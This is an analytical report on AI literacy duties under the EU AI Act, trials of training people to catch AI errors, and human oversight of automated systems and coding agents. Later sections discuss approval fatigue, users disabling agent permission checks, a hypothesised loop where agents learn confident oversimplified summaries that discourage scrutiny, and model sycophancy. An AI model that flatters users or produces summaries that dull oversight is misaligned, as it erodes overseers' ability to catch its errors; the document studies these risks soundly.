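Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others operating AI systems for them. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that this did not require exams or certificates. Organisations had to fit training to the system, its risks and the employee's role. CMS advised them to keep records and doubted that handing out a user manual would be enough.

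*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this text on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people. They must still consider what those people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on applying the Act, must recommend common objectives.

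Recital 8 of the regulation gives the reasons. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty would not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The recital also refers to data showing an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. It states that literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it.

The case for the change is partly practical, since an employer can provide a course but cannot make every employee learn from it. There is also no agreed test of how much AI literacy is sufficient, so a five-person firm that uses a chatbot to polish emails could spend a lot on legal advice about what it must do. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the new wording as pragmatic and stresses that the duty remains. AI Campus offers courses on AI, so it has an interest in a duty that employers consider manageable.

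The case against this change is that an employer can now comply without anyone learning much. A hospital that shows its doctors a video has arguably supported their literacy, even if they still accept wrong advice as often as before. The resulting harm falls on patients, so the hospital has less reason to pay for training than they would want. The recital's last reason is also weak, because companies that already make literacy a priority lose little from a strict duty, and the law matters for the companies that don't.

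The difference may be modest in practice. The old duty already required only best efforts, and CMS expected national authorities to start enforcing it only in August 2026, so the stricter wording lapsed before anyone could see its effect. Dropping the guarantee for each individual was reasonable, but legislators could have required large deployers of high-risk systems to test whether their staff, as a group, catch known errors. That would have linked the duty to safety without making any employer responsible for one person's score. The Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which depends on people who can catch such errors.

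### Shifting the burden to users

A more basic criticism of literacy programmes is that they ask users to make up for faults that developers could fix. The supplier of the housing adviser's tool could have its software look up every citation in a legal database and remove any that do not exist. If it instead tells 5,000 advisers to be careful, and each spends an hour a week on checks, together they spend 5,000 hours a week on a problem the supplier could largely solve once. The supplier can also blame an adviser who misses a false case.

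Tadimalla and colleagues, who favour AI literacy, share part of this concern. They cite research suggesting that requiring a "human in the loop" may be ineffective and may shift blame to people who cannot control the decision. They also note that AI companies are paying for AI education. Microsoft has pledged $4 billion for schools, and Microsoft and OpenAI sponsor teacher training.

Companies that sell AI may have different interests from users who want to assess it critically. Tully and colleagues advise companies that they may benefit from marketing AI to people with low AI literacy and promoting its aura of magic, but add that companies should not exploit these customers. A company that marketed AI this way would have little commercial reason to explain how its product fails.

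The usual reply is that nobody proposes literacy as a substitute for better systems. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou argues for investing in the skills of clinicians, patients and the people who buy and govern AI, alongside technical and regulatory work. She suggests that gaps in literacy may have contributed to several failures in health care, but presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

AI literacy protects more people when those who have it can reject or change the system, as one of her examples illustrates. An algorithm for identifying patients who needed extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted costs, and the health system had spent less on them. A nurse looking at one patient's score could hardly have noticed this, but a manager might have by asking exactly what the software predicted before buying it.

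The reply is also persuasive where no developer can remove the error. Software can confirm that a court case exists, but it is much less reliable at judging whether the case helps this tenant. If the adviser opened a general-purpose chatbot in a browser, nobody has designed a legal check around it. The adviser needs to know that the answer may be false, at least until suppliers build tools that do more of the checking.

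The criticism is right about how some organisations use literacy, especially when a supplier's contract makes the user responsible for verifying everything. A regulator or buyer can counter this by requiring the supplier to deal with the errors it could detect at reasonable cost before leaving the rest to trained users. For the housing adviser's tool, the supplier would have to remove the invented cases, and the charity would have to have someone who knows housing law read the real ones.

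## Training users: what the trials show

The charity needs to know which lessons about language models would help its housing advisers catch a false citation. Training can work in several ways, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

### Four kinds of training

The simplest kind of training teaches *facts about AI*. The charity could explain why language models sometimes invent cases, in the hope that advisers who expect errors will look for them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest correcting particular misconceptions, since many users don't know how a model's output can be flawed. They also recommend plain summaries of how well a model performs, because a score of 85% on a standard test means little to most people.

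Training in *prompting skill* teaches people to give a model better instructions. For example, an adviser who asks for cases that prove her client right may get a more one-sided answer than one who asks how courts have ruled on the question. The training aims to reduce errors in the model's output, but it does not help the adviser recognise those that remain.

In *practice with planted failures*, advisers work through a set of answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and then find out which errors they missed. This method relies on experience, since an adviser who has fallen for an invented case may keep checking for longer than one who has only heard that it can happen.

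In *role-specific drills*, users practise the check itself. The adviser looks up each case, finds the relevant passage and decides whether it helps the tenant. With practice she should get faster and better at this, which makes her more likely to do it on a busy day.

A course can combine all four, but a trial that compares the whole course with no course cannot show which part worked.

### Experiencing failures

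The case for practice with failures comes from research on industrial control rooms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A software aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students how well they had detected the faults.

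In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only been warned, 80% missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses by the aid in training. The second group had also checked the system more often while nothing seemed wrong, requesting information about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

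The effect was narrow, however. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to see that it was wrong. An earlier experiment by members of the same team found the reverse pattern. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Training therefore needs to include each kind of failure that people should be able to catch.

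The students who had only been warned soon caught up. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of them failed to notice, compared with 18% of the trained students. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from training. The advantage of training is that users first see the aid fail where it can't hurt anyone.

The spacecraft experiment tested only 23 students, and some of those who had practised still missed faults. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, but it would be too pessimistic to say that practice has no effect.

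Practice also gives people feedback they may not get at work. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice within a few rounds, but they learned after each round whether the advice had been right. The researchers expected the adjustment to be weaker without this feedback and designed a second experiment to test this.

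Simply urging people to be suspicious seems to work less well. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

### Trials in which everyone was trained

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

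Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half of the physicians saw error-free recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had seen which version.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
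|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group may never have read the errors.

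The trial shows that physicians can remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show what the training achieved. Errors in the advice lowered the trained physicians' scores by 14 points. If the same errors had lowered untrained physicians' scores by 28 points, training would have halved the drop. If untrained physicians' scores had also fallen by 14 points, training would have made no difference. If they had fallen by only five points, trained physicians would have been easier to mislead, perhaps because the course had made them more willing to use ChatGPT.

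The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, gives its aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias among doctors, so this limitation is not a flaw in the trial. But citing the result as evidence that AI literacy does not work is a mistake. The later traffic-light trial also recruited only trained physicians, so it has the same limitation.

A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measured how much access to a language model helped physicians who had already been trained to use one. In the trial, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed similar tasks. Those who could use a model scored 71.4% on average, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The abstract says this underscores the "critical need for AI education", but the trial can't show the effect of that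 education because both groups had received it.

In the earlier US trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians without such a course gained only two points from GPT-4. Training may explain some of the difference between that gain and this one, but nobody can tell how much. The US physicians scored 74% without AI, so they had much less room to improve, and the trials also differed in country, date and time allowed. Even the trained physicians scored 11.5 points lower than the language model did alone.

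In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 were more accurate after consulting it and 26 were less accurate.

Students in both groups rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining foundational teaching, practice on cases and a staff-led debriefing. This is close to a role-specific drill. However, the exercise had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the lecture reduced the number of students the chatbot misled.

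### Reading about AI and practising with it

Studies in schools have included comparison groups. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19 to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes, and took pupils about four minutes to read. The other was a general introduction that took about one minute. All the pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT-4o. Four of the answers were wrong.

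| | Longer text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right answers rejected | 37% | 19% |

Pupils who read the longer text rejected more right answers than the others did, a statistically significant increase. The difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. Overall, pupils who read the longer text correctly accepted or rejected answers 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others.

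Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils generally wary of ChatGPT, because general wariness should also have made them reject more wrong answers. But the study was too small to rule out general wariness. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of wrong answers accepted, from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. An 18-point fall is well within that range, and would match the fall in acceptance of right answers.

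The time pupils took to decide is also consistent with general wariness. Those who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Across both groups, pupils who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases, little better than guessing among the four options they were given.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment in which a brief warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. In a 2023 experiment they also cite, a five-minute lesson reduced both overreliance and under-reliance. They suggest that people may trust the simulated systems in earlier studies differently from a real language model. The 2021 warning was also more specific than a general account of ChatGPT's limits, since it told people when to be careful.

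*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a longer, more practical course at a French middle school, a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, and discussed faults in a model's answers. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

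Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had secretly left important information out of half the prompts, so those prompts tended to produce poor answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
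| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference on good prompts could be due to chance. Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at telling good answers from poor ones when they judged whether the chatbot was correct. Untrained pupils scored much lower when they rewrote a good prompt, but trained pupils did not, and they may have had a better idea of what information to keep.

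These results are more encouraging than the Estonian ones, but the studies differed in several ways. The French pupils had two hours of teaching with practice, while the Estonian pupils had four minutes of reading. The Estonian study measured whether pupils accepted a wrong answer. The French one mostly measured how they questioned the chatbot, and a pupil who asks a good follow-up question can still believe a false reply.

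The French study is also weaker in one respect, because the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less able or less interested, excluding them would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

### Playing the part of a model

A newer approach has people play the part of a language model in training. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a tutorial that takes about 15 minutes. Participants first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. These tasks correspond to the main stages of a model's training. The comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

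Afterwards, each of the 274 participants interacted with one of three AI systems. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one asked for money without a specific cause, and one promoted certain hotels in a booking task. No real money changed hands, but the researchers told participants to behave as if it would.

The tutorial raised people's average rating of their own AI literacy from 51 to 55 points on a scale of 10 to 70. It also reduced the odds that the AI would persuade them by 42%. If 50 of every 100 people in the comparison group had been persuaded, this would mean about 37 in the tutorial group. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% reduction to a 65% reduction, so the true effect could be close to zero or much larger.

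People who rated their own literacy higher were no harder to persuade, so the gain in self-rated literacy did not explain the resistance. The resistance may have come instead from the parts of the tutorial that dealt with persuasion directly, which showed examples of manipulation and had people write persuasive messages about losing weight. Participants may have recognised tactics they had just used themselves, in which case a lesson on sales tricks might have worked just as well.

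Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the request for a genuine charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, because an AI system can also persuade people to do something good for them, such as exercise. They see some signs of discernment among people who agreed to pay. Those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the system with no cause ($43, compared with $61). This evidence is weak because the groups were small and included only people who had already agreed to pay.

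Resisting persuasion is also different from catching an error. Someone who refuses to send money to a chatbot may still copy a false citation from it.

### Teaching people to avoid agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It is a particular problem for training because the user's mistake becomes part of the advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied whether better prompting could help.

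Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance for survival in imaginary emergencies. Twice before training and twice after, they made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and gave a final answer. Everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

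People who started with more wrong items received advice with more wrong items in it. The more of a person's errors the model repeated, the worse their final answer was. With the specialised training, the odds that the model put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had were about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. The training did not reduce the share of errors that the model repeated, and final answers did not become more accurate.

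Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the model may repeat what is in the conversation, even without any tendency to please, because words already there make similar words more likely. If so, asking for criticism cannot fully undo the effect of a wrong answer the user has already typed. Starting a new conversation without that answer, or having the software do this automatically, might help more.

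The partial improvement is uncertain for two reasons. The group given specialised training started with rankings closer to the model's, so some of the fall in agreement might have happened anyway. Both groups had also learned about sycophancy, so the experiment compared two kinds of training and may have missed a benefit they shared.

### How far the results go

The trials differ so much in their comparisons and outcomes that an average of their results would mean little.

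| Trial | People analysed | What the comparison group received | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | A warning without experience of failures | Faults missed and wrong diagnoses followed |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 | A short introduction to ChatGPT | Wrong answers accepted and right ones rejected |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | 116 | No workshop | Prompts accepted, follow-up questions and scores |
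| Fan and colleagues | 274 | A video on the history of AI | Agreeing to pay or choosing a promoted hotel |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | 60 | General training in prompting | User errors repeated by the AI and final accuracy |

Several of the trials are too small to detect a useful effect. With about 18 pupils in each group, Puppart and Aru needed a difference in overreliance of about 27 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect a 10-point difference equally reliably, they would have needed about 130 pupils in each group. Yet a 10-point reduction would be worth having if it took four minutes of reading and did not make people reject more right answers.

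Some trials also measure outcomes far removed from actual harm. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions without changing their intention to ask safer ones. Training should aim for this selective caution, but the trial measured stated intentions, and people do not always act as they intend.

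The effects may not last. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the other trials in the table tested people the same day or soon after training. A charity that trains its advisers once a year needs the effect to last for months, during which most of the answers they check will be correct. In the spacecraft experiment, trained students stayed alert through nine faults that the aid handled properly, but the test took only 100 minutes.

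It is also unclear whether training carries over to new models. Most of the recent experiments used GPT-4o or a smaller version of it, and newer models make different mistakes. In the spacecraft experiment, practice with one kind of failure did not protect people from another kind in the same software. People who learn to spot an old model's typical errors may therefore miss a new model's errors, or waste time looking for ones the new model doesn't make. Habits such as looking up every source should carry over better, but none of these trials tested that.

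### A trial that could settle the matter

A convincing trial would compare trained and untrained users and give both groups right and wrong advice. The supplier of the housing advisers' tool, which has 5,000 users, could run one by randomly assigning about 400 advisers to three equal groups. The first would practise with planted failures, and the second would have an equally long lesson on how AI works. The third would carry on as usual and be trained after the trial, so that nobody missed out.

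All three groups would then check the same set of answers, a few of which contained false or misused cases. The supplier would separately count the wrong answers the advisers accepted and the right ones they rejected, so that it did not mistake general suspicion for skill.

It would repeat the test three months later with new cases, and again after replacing the model. If the benefit had faded after three months, the advisers would need regular practice. If it disappeared with the new model, the supplier would have to retrain the advisers after every major update, and having the software check the citations might be cheaper.

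## Human oversight: what a person needs to be able to intervene

*Human oversight* means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, stop or overrule it. Many laws and company policies rely on it as a safeguard, so it matters whether that person can do these things in practice. For example, a housing adviser who has learned to spot cases invented by an AI system can't catch one if her manager sends the letter before she has checked it.

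### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if four conditions hold:

- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and how to prevent it.
- *Causal power*: they can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
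- *Self-control*: they can decide freely, act on the decision and keep their attention on the task.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that scores each claim for fraud risk and proposes stopping the payments when the score is high. An officer reviews 60 of these proposals in an eight-hour day. Suppose also that a developer uses an AI agent to write code, and the agent asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command.

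| Condition | Benefits officer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Sees the score but not the records behind it, so she can't tell that the software has confused two people with the same name | Sees a command to delete a folder, but doesn't know that the folder holds the only copy of some customer data |
| Causal power | Can reject the proposal, but this week's payment has already stopped | Can refuse any action before it happens |
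| Self-control | Has at most eight minutes per case, all day | Has approved 150 harmless actions since lunch |
| Fitting intentions | Must write a report when she rejects a proposal, but not when she accepts one | Wants to finish the work today |

All four conditions have to hold, so strengthening one does not make up for the lack of another. A course on AI might help the officer doubt a score, but to get the claimant's rent paid, the office has to keep paying the claimant until the officer has decided. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

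Sterz and colleagues expect people who must explain their decisions to pay more attention, but they warn that someone who must file a report after each override, like the officer, may let a wrong output stand. Her office could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where she accepts the output.

Aims can also conflict when the same person uses a system and oversees it. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfair rankings but also to invite only the best candidates. These duties clash if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot stop a person with bad intentions, but that more motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely.

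Sterz and colleagues deliberately left open how much knowledge or power the conditions require, because someone supervising a factory robot needs a stop button, while someone checking university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation. Their account is also conceptual, and they have not tested whether organisations that meet the conditions have fewer harmful errors. It is still useful as a checklist, because an office can find many of the gaps without an experiment before it switches the software on, such as payments being stopped before anyone has reviewed them.

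### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. A third group requires human involvement to be "meaningful", for example by making sure the person understands the algorithm and can override it.

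Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. When people use their discretion, they often make decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London instead trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

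Green's second argument is that oversight that doesn't work makes a flawed system look acceptable if people believe it works. For example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so a score that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless.

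The evidence for Green's first argument is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people did catch a system's errors. In one, which Green also mentions, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistakes made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. This fits with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combining people and AI helps where people are better at the task. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong, but it is reasonable to make each agency show that its own staff can.

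Under Green's proposed alternative, *institutional oversight*, the benefits office would have to publish a written case for using its software and win approval in a public review before it could use it. The office would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since Green would ban some applications outright. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how well the software has performed in rigorous, open tests.

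If officers only apply a fixed rule and the software is trustworthy, Green would let the software make most decisions. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is poor, people should decide without it. In between, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the software helps them. Green suggests testing first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, then with officers, and monitoring overrides once the system is in use.

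The argument about legitimacy is harder to answer by improving oversight. Green says that even perfect oversight would not justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as facial recognition that expands police surveillance, and would make critics' objections easier to dismiss. But his evidence that oversight policies lead governments to adopt bad systems consists of individual cases, without a comparison between governments that have such policies and those that don't. His proposal could also become a formality if agencies published long reports that few people read, although it would at least put agency leaders on record as having approved the system.

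### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person operating an automated system can take the blame for an accident even though they had only limited control. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though the plant's managers had ignored recurring faults and the designers had left out the reading the operators needed.

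Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had mostly flown aircraft in which they monitored the automation. One of them raised the nose and the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again.

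The official French report described a combination of causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover itself is the problem, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Sterz and colleagues offer conditions that help us judge when such blame is unfair. They hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The operators at Three Mile Island had the causal power to turn the pumps on and off, but lacked the information to know which was right.

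One objection to the idea of a moral crumple zone is that it could excuse people who did have control. The Uber safety driver in Tempe, for example, could have watched the road instead of her phone. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight of self-driving cars will fail if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Dullness would explain drifting attention, but it is a weaker excuse for watching a phone. On their account, several parties can also be responsible for the same harm, so holding the driver responsible does not clear Uber.

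Elish does not claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries. Elish writes about public perception, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

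Blaming the operator can leave the cause of the harm in place. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer, but neither had chosen to buy the software.

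### Why AI agents are harder to oversee

Unlike the benefits officer, who reviews one output at a time, someone using an AI agent may have to supervise hundreds of actions while doing their own work. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that current agents make good oversight unlikely and gradually make people less able to provide it.

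The first difficulty is that the user has several roles at once. The developer has to pursue his own goal, authorise the agent's actions, judge whether they are correct and safe, and foresee their possible consequences. He is also in much the same position as Sterz and colleagues' hiring manager, because refusing an action delays work he wants to finish.

A second difficulty is that an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than a person can read them. Mitchell and colleagues say that even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

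Frequent requests for permission also lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the coding agent asks for permission by default before every file change and command, and that some developers switch these checks off altogether. The developer in the example would spend 50 minutes on his 150 requests if he took 20 seconds to understand each one, but only five minutes if he clicked "approve" after two seconds. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, does not expect people to behave safely just because they are asked to click "OK" every few steps.

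A high approval rate does not prove that users are fatigued. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article on security, mentions that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. If 93% of the requested actions were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93%. The important question is whether users refuse the harmful actions.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signals of what users approve. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for confident, oversimplified summaries, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not show that it has happened. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires, a claim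 that depends on separate evidence about skill loss.

### What users of a coding agent do

The best large-scale data on how people supervise agents comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic's report on how people use its own commercial product, Claude Code. Users can approve each action or choose full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. They can also interrupt it while it works. A "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

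| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one. On this reading, experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, so their attention goes where it is needed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

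These figures also fit growing complacency. After hundreds of sessions without a serious problem, a user may stop looking, just as a pharmacist may stop checking kidney results. The increase in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some were because the user already had enough help.

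Users who interrupt an agent more often can still supervise it less effectively. Suppose new users interrupt 50 of 1,000 turns, catching 32 of 80 serious errors, or 40%. Experienced users give the agent harder tasks, in which it makes 200 serious errors per 1,000 turns. They interrupt 90 turns, catching 60 of the errors, or 30%. They interrupt nearly twice as often as new users but miss 140 errors, compared with 48 for new users.

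Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. It also notes that manual approval is the default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. Users who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been keener to delegate from the start.

Logs record clicks, so they cannot show whether a user who let the agent run was watching it. They also don't show whether an uninterrupted turn was harmless, or whether the user found a mistake later by testing the code. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they relied on Claude to classify it. Distinguishing better supervision from complacency would require planting known errors in an agent's work and comparing how many of them new users stop with how many experienced users stop.

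Other figures suggest that people supervise agents less on complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. Among businesses and developers that connect their own software to Claude, 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though a typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

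Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but what is known about attention supports it. The data do not show that watching an agent and interrupting it works better than approving each action, and it may work less well outside programming. Anthropic points out that people can test software before releasing it, whereas in other fields checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

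### Remedies for developers and deployers

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to take on work that now falls mostly on users. Developers could define what an agent may do without permission, so that it asks only about decisions that need human judgement. The agent could finish a whole unit of work, and automatic checks could deal with anything that doesn't need judgement, before the user sees all the changes together. Before an important action, the software could ask the user to choose between alternatives or to say what evidence would change their mind.

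Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could stop rewarding staff for the volume of work they approve, and assign the approval of an output to someone who does not benefit from it. They could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They could also track whether people spend less time on reviews as the work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

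These remedies can work against each other. Asking the developer a probing question before each of the agent's 150 actions would make his fatigue worse. It makes more sense to reduce the number of requests first. Perhaps 145 of the actions affect only a copy of the project that he can restore, and five affect customer data or the live website. The agent could do the 145 without asking. He could then spend two minutes on each of the other five, and would have a much better chance of noticing the folder that holds the only copy.

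Nobody has yet shown that the full set of measures works for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues assembled it from research on other kinds of automation, and a few of the measures are their own untested ideas. Making people think first hardly changed overall accuracy in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. A small firm may also lack the staff for rotation.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent requires the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Claude Code data suggest that users do change how they supervise, but whether they get better at it is still an open question.

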